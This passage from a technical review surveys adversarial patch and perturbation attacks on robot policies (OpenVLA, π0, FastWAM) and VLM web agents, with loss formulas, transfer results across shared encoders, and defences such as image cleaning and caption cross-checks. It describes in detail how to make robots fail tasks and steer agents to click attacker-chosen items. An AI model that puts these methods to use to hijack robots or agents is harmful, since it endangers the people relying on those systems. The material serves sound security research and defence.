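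L_patch grows as a tile's clean vector becomes less similar to its own patched version than to the patched versions of other tiles. L_align grows when a tile's similarity to the instruction changes in either direction, for instance when the tiles showing a bowl stop resembling the word "bowl". (The paper prints each formula under the other's heading.)

The table shows average failure rates on LIBERO for OpenVLA, its later version OpenVLA-OFT, and π0.

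| Policy | No patch | Random noise patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

"Model-agnostic" in the paper's title refers to the objective, which works on different kinds of policy. Xu and colleagues made a new patch for each policy using that policy's own encoders, so these results don't measure transfer to a policy the attacker never had. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, and the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single printed patch would have to work in both views with the same pattern.

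The patches resembled robot arms, as did some of those made by Taowen Wang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also attribute OpenVLA's vulnerability to the narrow range of camera angles in its training data. They add that π0 trained on wrist-camera images from the start. This may explain why π0 held up better, although the two policies differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to resist such patches.

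### Three effects in one patch

UPA-RFAS, which Hui Lu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, targets unseen policies. The attacker has full access to one surrogate, OpenVLA, and makes a single patch without any information from the victim policies.

The main part of the objective again displaces features. One term grows with the distance between the clean and patched vectors, and a contrastive term, similar to L_patch, turns the patched vectors away from the clean ones.

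A second part of the attack is meant to draw the model's attention to the patch. Hui Lu and colleagues take the instruction tokens that already attend most to the image and measure how their attention shifts when the patch is added. The objective rewards attention gained by the patch's tiles and penalises attention gained elsewhere.

The last part creates a mismatch between the patch and the instruction by pulling the average vector of the patch's tiles towards those of common robot phrases, such as "pick up", "open" and "left", and pushing it away from the vector of the user's request. A robot told to put a bowl on a plate would then have a patch in view that its language model associates with other actions.

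The optimisation also includes a step meant to stop the patch from relying on the surrogate's quirks. Before improving the patch, it adds faint changes to each training image that weaken the patch's effect, so the patch has to work despite them. Research on image classifiers had found that attacks made on slightly hardened models transfer better, and this step imitates a hardened model without training one. The attacker needs the faint changes only while training the patch.

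### What the lower bound guarantees

Hui Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. They assume that the victim's vectors are close to a linear function of the surrogate's:

f_victim(x) = f_surrogate(x) · A + e(x)

A is a fixed matrix and e(x) is whatever the linear function misses. If the patch moves the surrogate's vector by Δz, it moves the victim's by Δg = Δz · A + Δe. Multiplying by A can shrink a vector, but never to less than σ_min times its length, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of A. If Δe is never longer than ε, it follows that

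‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min ‖Δz‖ − ε

Suppose σ_min is 0.5, the patch moves the surrogate's vector by 10, and ε is 2. The victim's vector then moves by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If the patch moved the surrogate's vector by 20, the victim's would move by at least 8. But if σ_min is 0.1, the lower bound for the original patch is −1, which is useless because a length can't be negative.

σ_min is quite likely to be near zero. It measures how well the worst-preserved direction in the surrogate's vectors survives in the victim's, so it is zero if the surrogate encodes even one feature that has no counterpart in the victim. Hui Lu and colleagues report that the best-matched directions of two policies' vectors correlate almost perfectly, but σ_min depends on the worst-matched direction. They don't report σ_min or ε.

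The reported R² for a linear fit is about 0.654, so the fit explains roughly 65% of the variance in the victim's vectors. The remaining error is typically about 59% as large as the variation in those vectors (the square root of 0.346). This means ε could be large, and a patch designed to produce unusual vectors could make the fit even worse.

The bound covers only how far the vectors move, so even a large guaranteed movement wouldn't guarantee a failed task. It explains how a patch could transfer, but experiments are needed to show whether one does.

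### Large effects on relatives, small ones on π0

The table shows average task success on LIBERO, with 100 trials per suite. "Best older patch" is whichever of six versions of Taowen Wang and colleagues' attacks reduced success the most.

| Victim | No patch | Simulated: best older patch | Simulated: UPA-RFAS | "Physical": best older patch | "Physical": UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w (OpenVLA-OFT trained on all suites) | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
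| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

The "simulated" and "physical" settings differ in how the patch was made. Hui Lu and colleagues optimised the simulated-setting patch on LIBERO images with a LIBERO-tuned OpenVLA, and the physical-setting patch on recordings of real robots with the original OpenVLA. In both settings, the attacked policies ran in the LIBERO simulator. The 40.25% result therefore shows that a patch made from real images can work in simulation, but it doesn't come from a printed patch.

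They ran a small test on a real robot, with three tasks and three repetitions. The robot failed every time with the patch in view, but they don't report a comparison with a harmless print.

The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% is far too large for an ordinary obstruction to explain, but the two models are closely related, since OpenVLA-oft-w was derived from OpenVLA. The lack of a random-patch control matters much more for π0, which has a different base model. UPA-RFAS lowered π0's success by 6 to 8.5 points, and random noise alone lowered it by about five points in Xu and colleagues' tests.

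When Hui Lu and colleagues removed parts of the objective, dropping the feature terms weakened the attack most. For the suite-specific victims in the "physical" setting, it raised the victims' task success from 61.5% to 85.75%. Dropping attention capture raised it only to 62.5%, and dropping the instruction mismatch raised it to 63.5%. With 400 trials per condition, chance could easily produce the last two differences.

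Another test makes the role of the phrases harder to judge. Success was 71.25% with only verbs as the target phrases and 75% with only directions. Both patches did worse than the one with no mismatch term. Poorly chosen phrases may misdirect the optimisation, or patches from separate runs may vary a lot.

### Posing as the robot's arm

Fu and colleagues drew on the arm-like patterns in earlier patches to argue that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, however it represents actions. A policy that mistakes the patch for its arm will plan from the wrong starting point.

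VLA-Hijack pushes the image's vectors away from their clean values, most strongly where the encoder's attention is highest, often on the real robot arm. It also pulls the patch's vectors towards those of words such as "arm" and "claw" and towards the average vector of the real arm. Without the first step, the attack did little better than older attacks on UniVLA, apparently because the real arm still influenced the encoder more than the patch did.

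Fu and colleagues made a patch from real recordings with OpenVLA and tested it on 12 policies in LIBERO. Their average failure rate was 63.68%, compared with 16.08% for random noise, 23.45% for a plain picture of an arm and at most 21.02% for earlier attacks.

| Victims, four versions each | No patch | Random noise | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 31.9% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 6.9% | 73.5% |
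| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 9.6% | 17.8% |

So a third of the victims were versions of the surrogate. The UniVLA results are the strongest evidence that the patches transfer to another design, although the version for the Goal suite failed only 17.8% of the time. CronusVLA, which uses several frames at once, mostly kept working. If every policy depended on finding its arm in the same way, CronusVLA's results should have been closer to UniVLA's.

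### A patch made on a video encoder

World action models are robot policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. Many build on video generators, so they process camera images with the generator's encoder rather than CLIP or SigLIP. *TAPDreamer* (Xuanyu Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) optimised a patch using only one such public encoder and six frames from a single task, maximising the average difference between the encoder's outputs for clean and patched frames.

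The patch covered about 6.5% of the input. On LIBERO, it cut the FastWAM policy's success rate from 97.65% to zero, while random noise in the same place lowered it only to 81.45%. The same patch cut the success rates of two versions of another policy, DreamWAM, to between 1% and 1.5%. A second patch, made for the RoboTwin benchmark, cut the Motus policy's success rate from 86.62% to 10.6%.

The encoder's self-attention spread the patch's effect beyond the patch itself. Before that layer, less than 1% of the change in the encoder's vectors (measured by squared size) lay outside the patch's area; after it, 71% did. For random noise, the share stayed below 1%.

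However, the patch's effect depended heavily on its position. When Xuanyu Lu and colleagues moved it unchanged from one corner of the image to another, FastWAM completed 93.5% to 95% of its tasks. A new patch optimised for the new corner again cut success to zero. The researchers also tested the attack on a real SO-101 arm, where FastWAM's success fell from 92% to zero and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%.

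### A patch under the object

The Object-Associated Patch Attack, published in November 2026, puts the patch on the table beneath an object the robot must move. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Yiqian Liu and colleagues render the patch as a 25 cm square in the simulated scene, with matching perspective and occlusion in both camera views.

The surrogate is FastWAM, which produces 32 actions at a time. Just before the final step that turns its internal vectors into actions, it has one vector for each of the 32. The attack compares these vectors with a clean image (H_c) and a patched one (H_p), and maximises one of two distances:

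D_R = RMS(H_p − H_c) / RMS(H_c)

D_C = 1 − cos(H_p, H_c)

RMS is the root mean square, a measure of typical size. D_R measures changes in both length and direction, while D_C measures only changes in direction. Neither targets a particular wrong movement, so a single patch can be optimised on ten tasks that need different movements. Those tasks came from LIBERO's Long suite, and the other three suites provided new tasks for testing.

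Yiqian Liu and colleagues tested the patch on FastWAM and on four policies they had not used to make it. They also remade four other attacks on FastWAM, with the same patch size and placement. Each table entry is the average task success over 400 trials, with D_R as the distance.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer | UPA-RFAS | Object-associated patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 41.50% | 48.75% | 35.25% |
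| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 88.50% | 81.00% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 82.00% | 74.50% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 84.75% | 66.25% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 74.50% | 49.00% | 24.25% |

A random patch under the object lowered π0's success rate by almost 17 percentage points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by another 52. Using D_C instead gave similar results, with 26% success on π0.

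Compared with a random patch, the optimised pattern reduced the success rate of FastWAM, the surrogate, by 27 points and those of the unseen policies by 38 to 52. FastWAM's drop was smaller partly because the random patch had already cut its success by a third. Even so, an attack that mainly exploited FastWAM's quirks should have had its largest effect on FastWAM.

A shared encoder can't explain these results either. FastWAM uses the encoder of a video generator (*Fast-WAM*, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use SigLIP, and the backbone in *LaWAM* (2026) is the VLM Qwen3-VL. But the policies all perform the same LIBERO tasks, so they may have learned to rely on how the table looks around the object they need to grasp.

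This complicates the case for attacking features. TAPDreamer disturbs only the encoder's output, and on the four unseen policies its patch did at most four points better than random noise. The second-best attack was Tae and Lee's DRIFT, which disturbs the movements a flow-matching policy predicts. It left π0 with 34.75% success and OpenVLA-OFT with 55.25%. So an attack on the encoder seems to transfer only if the victim has a similar encoder, while an attack nearer the actions can transfer if it doesn't depend on one policy's action format.

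### Moving the patch

Placement mattered about as much as the pattern. Yiqian Liu and colleagues tried the same patch at three spots on the table unrelated to the task. π0 succeeded between 50% and 77% of the time with the patch at those spots, compared with 24.25% when it was under the object. LaWAM succeeded between 80% and 91% of the time, compared with 41.75%.

An attacker can choose which part of a task fails by moving the patch. In the six tasks that involve moving two objects, Yiqian Liu and colleagues shifted the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second without changing its pattern. Across the five policies, robots completed only 10 of 300 trials. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly.

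The share was lowest for π0, at 63%, so its failures were less consistent. The test also lacks a random patch under the second object, so it's unclear how many failures came from the patch's pattern and how many from having any unfamiliar square there.

### Why UPA-RFAS looks weaker here

In Hui Lu and colleagues' own tests, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under UPA-RFAS ranged from 5.75% to 61.5%, depending on the version and setting. In the newer study, the rate was 66.25%. Hui Lu and Yi Yu worked on both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

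The surrogate probably matters most. The original patch came from OpenVLA, the direct ancestor of OpenVLA-OFT, and the new one came from FastWAM, which has a different encoder and training history. Transfer in the other direction is weak too. When Xuanyu Lu and colleagues pasted a UPA-RFAS patch made on a VLA into FastWAM's input, task success was 76.55%, barely below the 81.45% with random noise. Pang and colleagues found that patches transferred better to OpenVLA from a VLM with the same visual encoders than from one that shared only its language model.

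The patch was also rendered differently in the two studies. Hui Lu and colleagues pasted a square covering 5% of the image where it wouldn't hide any objects. In the newer study, the patch lies flat on the table, with an object on top and an arm passing over it. TAPDreamer's sensitivity to position suggests that a change in placement alone can make some patches fail, although the researchers in the newer study had optimised each attack for the new placement.

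UPA-RFAS was much more effective against π0 in the newer study, where π0's success rate under attack was 49%, compared with 83.5% to 86% in the earlier one. OpenVLA is not closely related to π0, so changing the surrogate did little to weaken the attack on π0, and a patch under the object does more harm to begin with. No experiment changed only the surrogate or only the rendering, so their separate effects remain unknown.

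### Taking control is harder to transfer

These attacks are all scored as successful whenever the robot fails its task. Patches meant to make a robot carry out a different task transfer much less well, even between versions of the same policy. *TRAP*, the attack on robots' written plans, achieved the attacker's task 48.05% of the time on the version of MolmoAct used to make the patch and 18.39% on another version. For InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33.10% to 9.20% on a version that also received the robot's joint state or similar readings as input.

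Ye and colleagues tried to improve on this by combining TRAP with TRACO, their method of updating the attack as the robot's path changes. When attacks were transferred between versions of InstructVLA, the combination succeeded 12% of the time in layouts used for optimisation and 8% in new ones, compared with 9.6% and 7.2% for TRAP alone.

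## Shared pretrained encoders as a common point of failure

Robot policies and web agents from different developers often contain the same public encoder or were built from the same public VLM. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when systems that look independent fail together because they share a part.

Suppose a warehouse runs two robots with different policies, so that one can take over when the other fails. If each fails 5% of its tasks and the failures are independent, both will fail the same task 0.25% of the time. If most failures come from an encoder that both policies use, the robots will tend to fail the same tasks, and the rate at which both fail could approach 5%.

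*GapAttack* (2026) describes a shared encoder as a common attack surface. Developers train an encoder such as CLIP once and reuse it for search, captioning and image generation, so testing one application can't show how much an attack on the encoder would damage the others.

### Which models share an encoder

Two models that start from the same encoder can end up with different versions of it. Some developers freeze the encoder, keeping its parameters fixed while they train the rest of the model. Others train it further, so their copy no longer matches the public one.

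| Model | Type | Encoder it started from | Trained further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VLM, tested in web agents | CLIP ViT-L/14 | No |
| Qwen3-VL | VLM, tested in web agents | SigLIP 2 | Yes |
| Kimi-VL | VLM, tested in web agents | SigLIP | Yes |
| Prismatic-7B | VLM | SigLIP and DINOv2 | No |
| OpenVLA | Robot policy built on Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Yes |
| PaliGemma-3B | VLM | SigLIP | Yes |
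| π0.5 | Robot policy built on PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | Yes, with much of the model |

According to Gupta and colleagues, the Prismatic developers attached an encoder to a language model and trained only the language model and the projector connecting it to the encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) describe much the same procedure for LLaVA in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. UniVLA, another robot policy, is also derived from Prismatic-7B.

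SigLIP appears in most rows, but most of the copies have had further training. Whether they still share a weakness depends on how much that training changed them.

### One pattern against many classifiers

The first experiments on this question used image classifiers that a developer makes by downloading a public encoder and adding a few layers to sort its vectors into categories. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which attacks such classifiers through the encoder alone. The attacker doesn't know which images the encoder was trained on or which categories the developer added.

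AdvEncoder trains a small network to produce one universal pattern. The training pushes the encoder's vectors for altered images away from those for the originals. It also rewards changes to fine texture, which image networks rely on heavily. The pattern is either a perturbation of up to 10/255 across the whole image or a patch covering 3% of it.

Zhou and colleagues attacked encoders made with 14 training methods. For each method, they attacked one encoder trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They tested each adversarial pattern on classifiers for four datasets, including one of traffic signs.

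| Encoder trained on | Perturbation, average success by training method | Patch, average success by training method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61–88% | 78–94% |
| ImageNet | 67–83% | 91–95% |

The patch succeeded 88% to 92% of the time against CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the ImageNet encoders. Giving every picture the same label would be wrong 90% of the time, so the patch left these classifiers with almost no useful information.

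The comparison includes older universal attacks but not a random pattern. In one setting, an older method called NAG succeeded 7% to 26% of the time, while AdvEncoder's perturbation succeeded 53% to 62% of the time. An arbitrary pattern is therefore unlikely to have done as well. AdvEncoder also still worked after Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned one of the encoders.

If the shared encoder is the cause, adding a different one should help. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) combined the attacked encoder with a second public one and a third that they trained themselves. On a task with ten kinds of animal, this raised accuracy under AdvEncoder's attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, before any training against attacks.

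However, the attack targeted only one of the three encoders, and an attacker with access to several can optimise against all of them. OpenVLA's two encoders both came from Prismatic-7B, so anyone who downloads that model can make a patch that disturbs both.

### What an attacker has to know about the fine-tuning

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker gains from knowing how a developer adapted a public encoder, or backbone. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 backbones, varying the dataset, the number of added layers, and whether they trained the backbone along with those layers.

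They then treated each classifier as a victim and used other classifiers from the same backbone as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. They also tried a "backbone attack", which uses only the original public file. It maximises 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and altered images' vectors, the same objective that ADVLA later used on robot policies.

Attacks made using a related classifier worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the developer had trained only the added layers, but were much weaker when the developer had trained the whole network. Of the things an attacker might not know, which layers the developer had trained mattered most, followed by the dataset. The number of added layers hardly mattered.

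The backbone attack did better than almost all the attacks through related classifiers, regardless of how the victim had been fine-tuned. For one backbone, Arakelyan and colleagues also made surrogates with the same dataset and fine-tuning method as the victims, changing only the batch size. On average, the original backbone was at least as good a surrogate as these models.

This may be because fine-tuning moves each classifier away from the backbone in a different direction. The backbone would then be closer to each classifier than the classifiers are to each other, and an attacker who has the public backbone would gain little by imitating the developer's training.

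The paper also reports that the backbone attack beat a strong black-box method, but that method could query the victim model only ten times per image, and the paper says such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. The paper also didn't test CLIP or SigLIP backbones, and its victim models only labelled images.

### Patches made on a robot policy's ancestor

Pang and colleagues tested the same idea on robots in October 2026. Their attacker has a public set of robot images and the public VLM that a robot policy was fine-tuned from, but has never had access to that policy or any other robot policy.

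They designed two losses, both of which the attacker minimises. The first disturbs the vectors that the projector passes to the language model:

L_vision = −L_patch + λ (1/N) Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, pᵢ′)

L_patch is the EDPA term that compares each tile's clean vector, pᵢ, with its patched version, pᵢ′, and with the patched versions of the other tiles. The coefficient λ weights the second term.

L_patch depends only on differences between similarities. Suppose a tile has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.5 to all the others. If a patch lowers these to 0.6 and 0.2, the first term doesn't change, although the tile's vector has moved much further from its clean value. The second term falls by 0.3λ, so the objective also rewards this kind of change.

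The second loss removes visual evidence for what the instruction mentions. For each image, Pang and colleagues list an object, an attribute and a spatial relation, such as "bowl", "black" and "next to the plate". They measure how strongly the image's vectors point towards these words inside the language model.

They do this with a logit lens. A language model ends with a matrix that has one row for each token, and it scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final vector by each row. A logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from a middle layer. If a tile's vector gets a high score for "bowl", the model has probably recognised a bowl there. Averaging these scores, with more weight on the tiles that scored highest in the clean image, gives the total evidence S. The loss is

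L_words = softplus((S_patched − S_clean + m)/a) + λ′ softplus((S_patched − S_low)/a)

where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that approaches zero as x falls. The first term pushes the evidence below its clean value by a margin m, and the second pushes it below a fixed low level, S_low. The constant a sets how sharply the loss responds, and λ′ weights the second term.

A joint attack starts with L_vision and adds L_words once the image vectors have changed enough. Delaying L_words made the attack stronger on LIBERO's Spatial suite, where OpenVLA succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 42.0% under L_vision alone and 47.0% when both losses ran from the start.

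### What OpenVLA and UniVLA inherited

Pang and colleagues optimised patches on Prismatic-7B and tested them on OpenVLA and UniVLA in the LIBERO simulator. Each patch covered 5% of the image at a random position. They used LIBERO images to make one set of patches and BridgeData V2, a large collection of real robot recordings, to make another. The table shows average task success over the four suites.

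| Patch | OpenVLA, LIBERO images | OpenVLA, real recordings | UniVLA, LIBERO images | UniVLA, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 68.75% | 93.08% | 93.08% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 48.98% | 67.55% | 67.55% |
| Grey square | 48.15% | 48.15% | 74.35% | 74.35% |
| EDPA, adapted | 46.20% | 44.50% | 59.10% | 60.00% |
| UPA-RFAS, adapted | 41.50% | 43.30% | 55.85% | 56.65% |
| L_vision | 35.50% | 35.25% | 48.05% | 51.70% |
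| L_words | 41.40% | 36.92% | 56.50% | 51.10% |
| Joint | 33.20% | 32.90% | 45.95% | 46.85% |

The joint patch made from LIBERO images lowered OpenVLA's success by about 36 percentage points, but random noise lowered it by 20, so the optimised pattern accounts for about 16 points. For UniVLA, it accounts for about 22 of 47 points. These effects are substantial for an attacker without access to either policy, but covering part of the camera's view caused more than half of each drop.

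The real recordings worked about as well as the simulated images, so the attacker doesn't need pictures of the victim's surroundings. The two older attacks probably did worse partly because they couldn't use all of their terms. For example, Pang and colleagues switched off UPA-RFAS's attention and instruction terms when they moved the attack to the ancestor.

Pang and colleagues conclude that inherited weakness matters most in tasks that require the robot to locate an object precisely. On OpenVLA, the joint patch lowered success by 27.2 percentage points more than random noise did on the Spatial suite, but by only 8.3 points more on the Long suite. Random noise had already cut success on the Long suite to 21.5%, leaving much less room for a further drop. Relative to success under random noise, the further drops were almost the same, 41% on the Spatial suite and 39% on the Long suite. On UniVLA,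 success fell slightly more on the Long suite (30.6 points) than on the Spatial suite (29.6 points).

A fairly small difference in each action was enough to cause these failures. On the Spatial suite, replacing random noise with the joint patch increased the average distance between OpenVLA's clean and patched actions only from about 0.65 to 0.73, but task success fell from 66.2% to 39.0%.

One patch made on Prismatic-7B harmed both policies, which is necessary for common-mode failure. But Pang and colleagues report each policy's average separately, so the results don't show how often both policies would fail the same task at the same time.

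### When the weakness isn't inherited

Patches lose most or all of their effect when they are made on a model other than the one the target was built from. Pang and colleagues also made patches to attack OpenVLA using LLaVA-1.5, which has a related language model but a CLIP encoder, and PaliGemma-3B, which has a different language model and a SigLIP encoder.

| Patch made on | L_vision | L_words | Joint |
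|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B, the real ancestor | 35.50% | 41.40% | 33.20% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.58% | 44.90% | 43.78% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 49.03% | 49.80% | 48.73% |

OpenVLA's success rate was 48.98% with random noise, so the patches from PaliGemma-3B were no more effective than noise. Both models started from SigLIP, which evidently doesn't guarantee that they share a weakness. The patches may have failed to transfer because each developer had trained its copy of SigLIP further and OpenVLA also uses DINOv2.

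Even the right ancestor was of little use against π0.5. Pang and colleagues optimised separate patches for its main and wrist cameras on PaliGemma-3B.

| Patch | π0.5, LIBERO images | π0.5, real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 96.60% |
| Random noise | 94.60% | 94.60% |
| Grey square | 94.40% | 94.40% |
| UPA-RFAS, adapted | 92.85% | 94.10% |
| L_vision | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| L_words | 92.20% | 93.00% |
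| Joint | 93.60% | 93.20% |
| Action-discrepancy patch made on OpenVLA | 87.70% | 82.90% |

The patch that harmed π0.5 most came from OpenVLA, which isn't its ancestor.

Pang and colleagues offer two explanations, which they didn't test separately. Training π0.5 changed a large fraction of PaliGemma's 3 billion parameters, so π0.5's features may no longer match PaliGemma's. The repeated flow-matching steps in π0.5 may also smooth out the patch's effect.

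Other experiments make the second explanation less convincing. Dai and colleagues disrupted π0.5 by altering object surfaces, despite its flow matching, and Tae and Lee found that errors introduced early in π0's flow-matching steps grew by the end. The change in features seems the more likely cause, although π0.5 may also just cope better with obstructions. It lost only two points under random noise, compared with 20 for OpenVLA.

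Researchers could separate the explanations by attaching a flow-matching action head to a frozen copy of PaliGemma and running the same attack. If the patches then worked, that would mean the retraining protects π0.5.

### Web agents from the same model family

Han and colleagues measured inherited vulnerability in web agents with WebMirage, their attack that makes an agent click on the attacker's item. They optimised a perturbation on one surrogate VLM and tested it unchanged on others, including newer versions of the surrogate, closely related models and models from different families.

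| Surrogate | Victim | Related? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | Yes | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | Yes | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Yes | 89.3% |
| Phi-3-Vision | Phi-3.5-Vision | Yes | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | Yes | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | Yes | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | No | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | No | 18.6% |
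| Phi-3-Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | No | 15.0% |
| Phi-3-Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | No | 4.5% |

Replacing a model with a close relative therefore offers little protection. An image made for Phi-3-Vision still worked 88.3% of the time after an upgrade to Phi-3.5-Vision. This is a stronger form of inherited vulnerability than Pang and colleagues found, because the attacked models clicked on the item the attacker had chosen rather than just failing.

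Across families, the perturbation pushed every victim towards the attacker's command, even when the click didn't change. The command's negative log-likelihood, which falls as a command becomes more probable, dropped by 32% to 70%. On OpenFlamingo it fell from 1.305 to 0.392. If these are averages per token, as in WebMirage's loss, the typical probability of each token rose from about 27% to 68%. The shift was large, but usually not enough to make the victim choose the attacker's item over the others on the page.

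### How much comes from the encoder

Han and colleagues point out that related models largely share their encoders and image preprocessing. These models usually also share much of their language model, projector and training data, so the high rates within a family can't show which shared part is responsible.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, changed only the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, keeping its projector and language model the same. They compared the original CLIP ViT-L/14 with copies retrained to resist attacks. Adversarial images optimised with the original CLIP, at a perturbation limit of 4/255, caused wrong answers 35.0% of the time when the model used that encoder and at most 0.6% of the time when it used a retrained copy.

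An identical language model and projector were therefore not enough for the attack to transfer. Retrained encoders are harder to fool with any image, which explains part of the drop. But attacks made on one retrained copy transferred better to the other retrained copies, so these copies shared some weaknesses that the original didn't have. Malik and colleagues likewise found that transfer between LLaVA variants depended mostly on the encoder, and that a shared language model added little.

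Pang and colleagues' results with two losses also suggest that the language model adds little to the attack. L_vision, which uses only the encoders and the projector, lowered OpenVLA's success 13.5 points below the level with random noise. Adding L_words, which also uses the language model, increased the drop to 15.8 points. With the LLaVA-1.5 patches, L_vision did about as well as L_words, so the small effect of those patches doesn't show that the language model matters.

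In WebMirage, the attack transferred between LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo only 23.8% of the time, although both use a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, though perhaps not the same version. Phi-3-Vision also uses a CLIP ViT-L/14, but images made to attack Phi-3-Vision worked on LLaVA-1.5 only 4.5% of the time. If a shared encoder were enough for the attack to transfer, these rates should have been much closer to the 81% to 94% found within model families.

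The difference probably depends on the attacker's goal. Corrupting the encoder's output can be enough to make a robot drop a bowl or a VLM give a wrong answer, but getting an agent to click on one particular item also requires altered vectors that make the language model choose that item. Each developer trains a separate projector, so two models can turn the same encoder output into quite different vectors for their language models. Gupta and colleagues' image jailbreaks had the same limitation.

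## Image cleaning and consistency checks for web agents

Someone who runs a web agent on a commercial model can't retrain the model's vision encoder, but they can add software that cleans images before the model receives them, compares the model's reading of an image with a second reading, or checks an action before the browser carries it out.

### Cleaning the pictures

Changing the pixels of an altered picture may stop the perturbation from working while leaving the product recognisable. Han and colleagues tested this against WebMirage, their attack that makes an agent click on the attacker's item. They applied each cleaning method to every product picture on the page, since a defender doesn't know which one an attacker has altered.

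| Cleaning | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Clean accuracy starts at 100% because the test includes only tasks that the agents had completed without an attack. The column shows how many of those tasks they still completed after image cleaning.

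Strong noise lowered the attack success rate (ASR) most, but it also made the agents fail more than 40% of the tasks they had been able to do. An agent that can't make out the pictures will click less often on both the attacker's item and the right one. Dividing the ASR by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this, giving 78% for strong noise, 83% for blur, 84% for JPEG compression and 90% for weaker noise. By this measure, strong noise was only slightly better than blur, which did not reduce accuracy.

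JPEG compression worked much better against PRAC, the attack that draws a model's attention to one product. This may be partly because PRAC's perturbation budget was half of WebMirage's. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) used a budget of only 2/255 against the open model LLaVA-1.5, and compression raised the model's accuracy on questions about the attacked images from 45% to 68%.

These figures can overstate a defender's protection in practice, because an attacker who expects compression can include it in the optimisation. Doing so restored part of PRAC's success rate.

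### A second reading of each picture

Wu and colleagues tested several defences on a GPT-4o agent that received captions from a small open model. Their captioner attack, which made that model write false captions, succeeded 31% of the time without a defence.

A safety prompt that told GPT-4o to ignore instructions planted in the page, and to trust the pictures when the text contradicted them, didn't lower the attack success rate (ASR). Neither did a stricter prompt that told the agent to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the agent received it lowered the ASR by seven tasks out of 200, to 27.5%. Paraphrasing may remove the commanding tone of a planted instruction, but it doesn't correct a false statement such as "this is the cheapest item".

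A more thorough check nearly eliminated the attack. GPT-4o captioned each picture on the page separately, and its caption replaced the existing one whenever the two disagreed. The perturbation, which the attacker had computed for the small captioner, had little effect on GPT-4o.

An attacker who knows about this check would target GPT-4o's captions instead, as Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack does. They estimate that this attack would beat the check at most 38% of the time, because it turned 38% of GPT-4o's captions in the attacker's favour. The rate would probably be lower, because an agent doesn't act on every false caption. But attacks on captions have improved since, as Nie and colleagues' results on newer commercial models show.

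The check also requires many extra model calls. About 70% of the pages in the study had more than ten pictures, so a ten-step task on such pages could need more than 100 extra calls. An agent could save the captions of pictures it had already checked, but it would still have to check new pictures on new pages.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reduces computation by running a quick test first. It makes ten altered copies of an image, using crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and passes them through the vision encoder. If the copies' vectors stay close to the original's, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model describes every copy, and software compares the descriptions. If they differ too much, a separate language model writes a final description from the details that most of them share.

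On clean pictures, LLaVA-1.5's captions had an average similarity to the correct captions of 0.723 with the defence and 0.722 without it. Under one attack, the defence raised the similarity from 0.268 to 0.716. Processing a picture took 1.8 seconds without a defence, 1.9 seconds if the picture passed the defence's first test, and 22.9 seconds if it went through every step.

About 5% of clean pictures failed the first test. A shop page may show twenty pictures, and if the errors are independent, at least one clean picture will trigger the slower steps on 64% of such pages.

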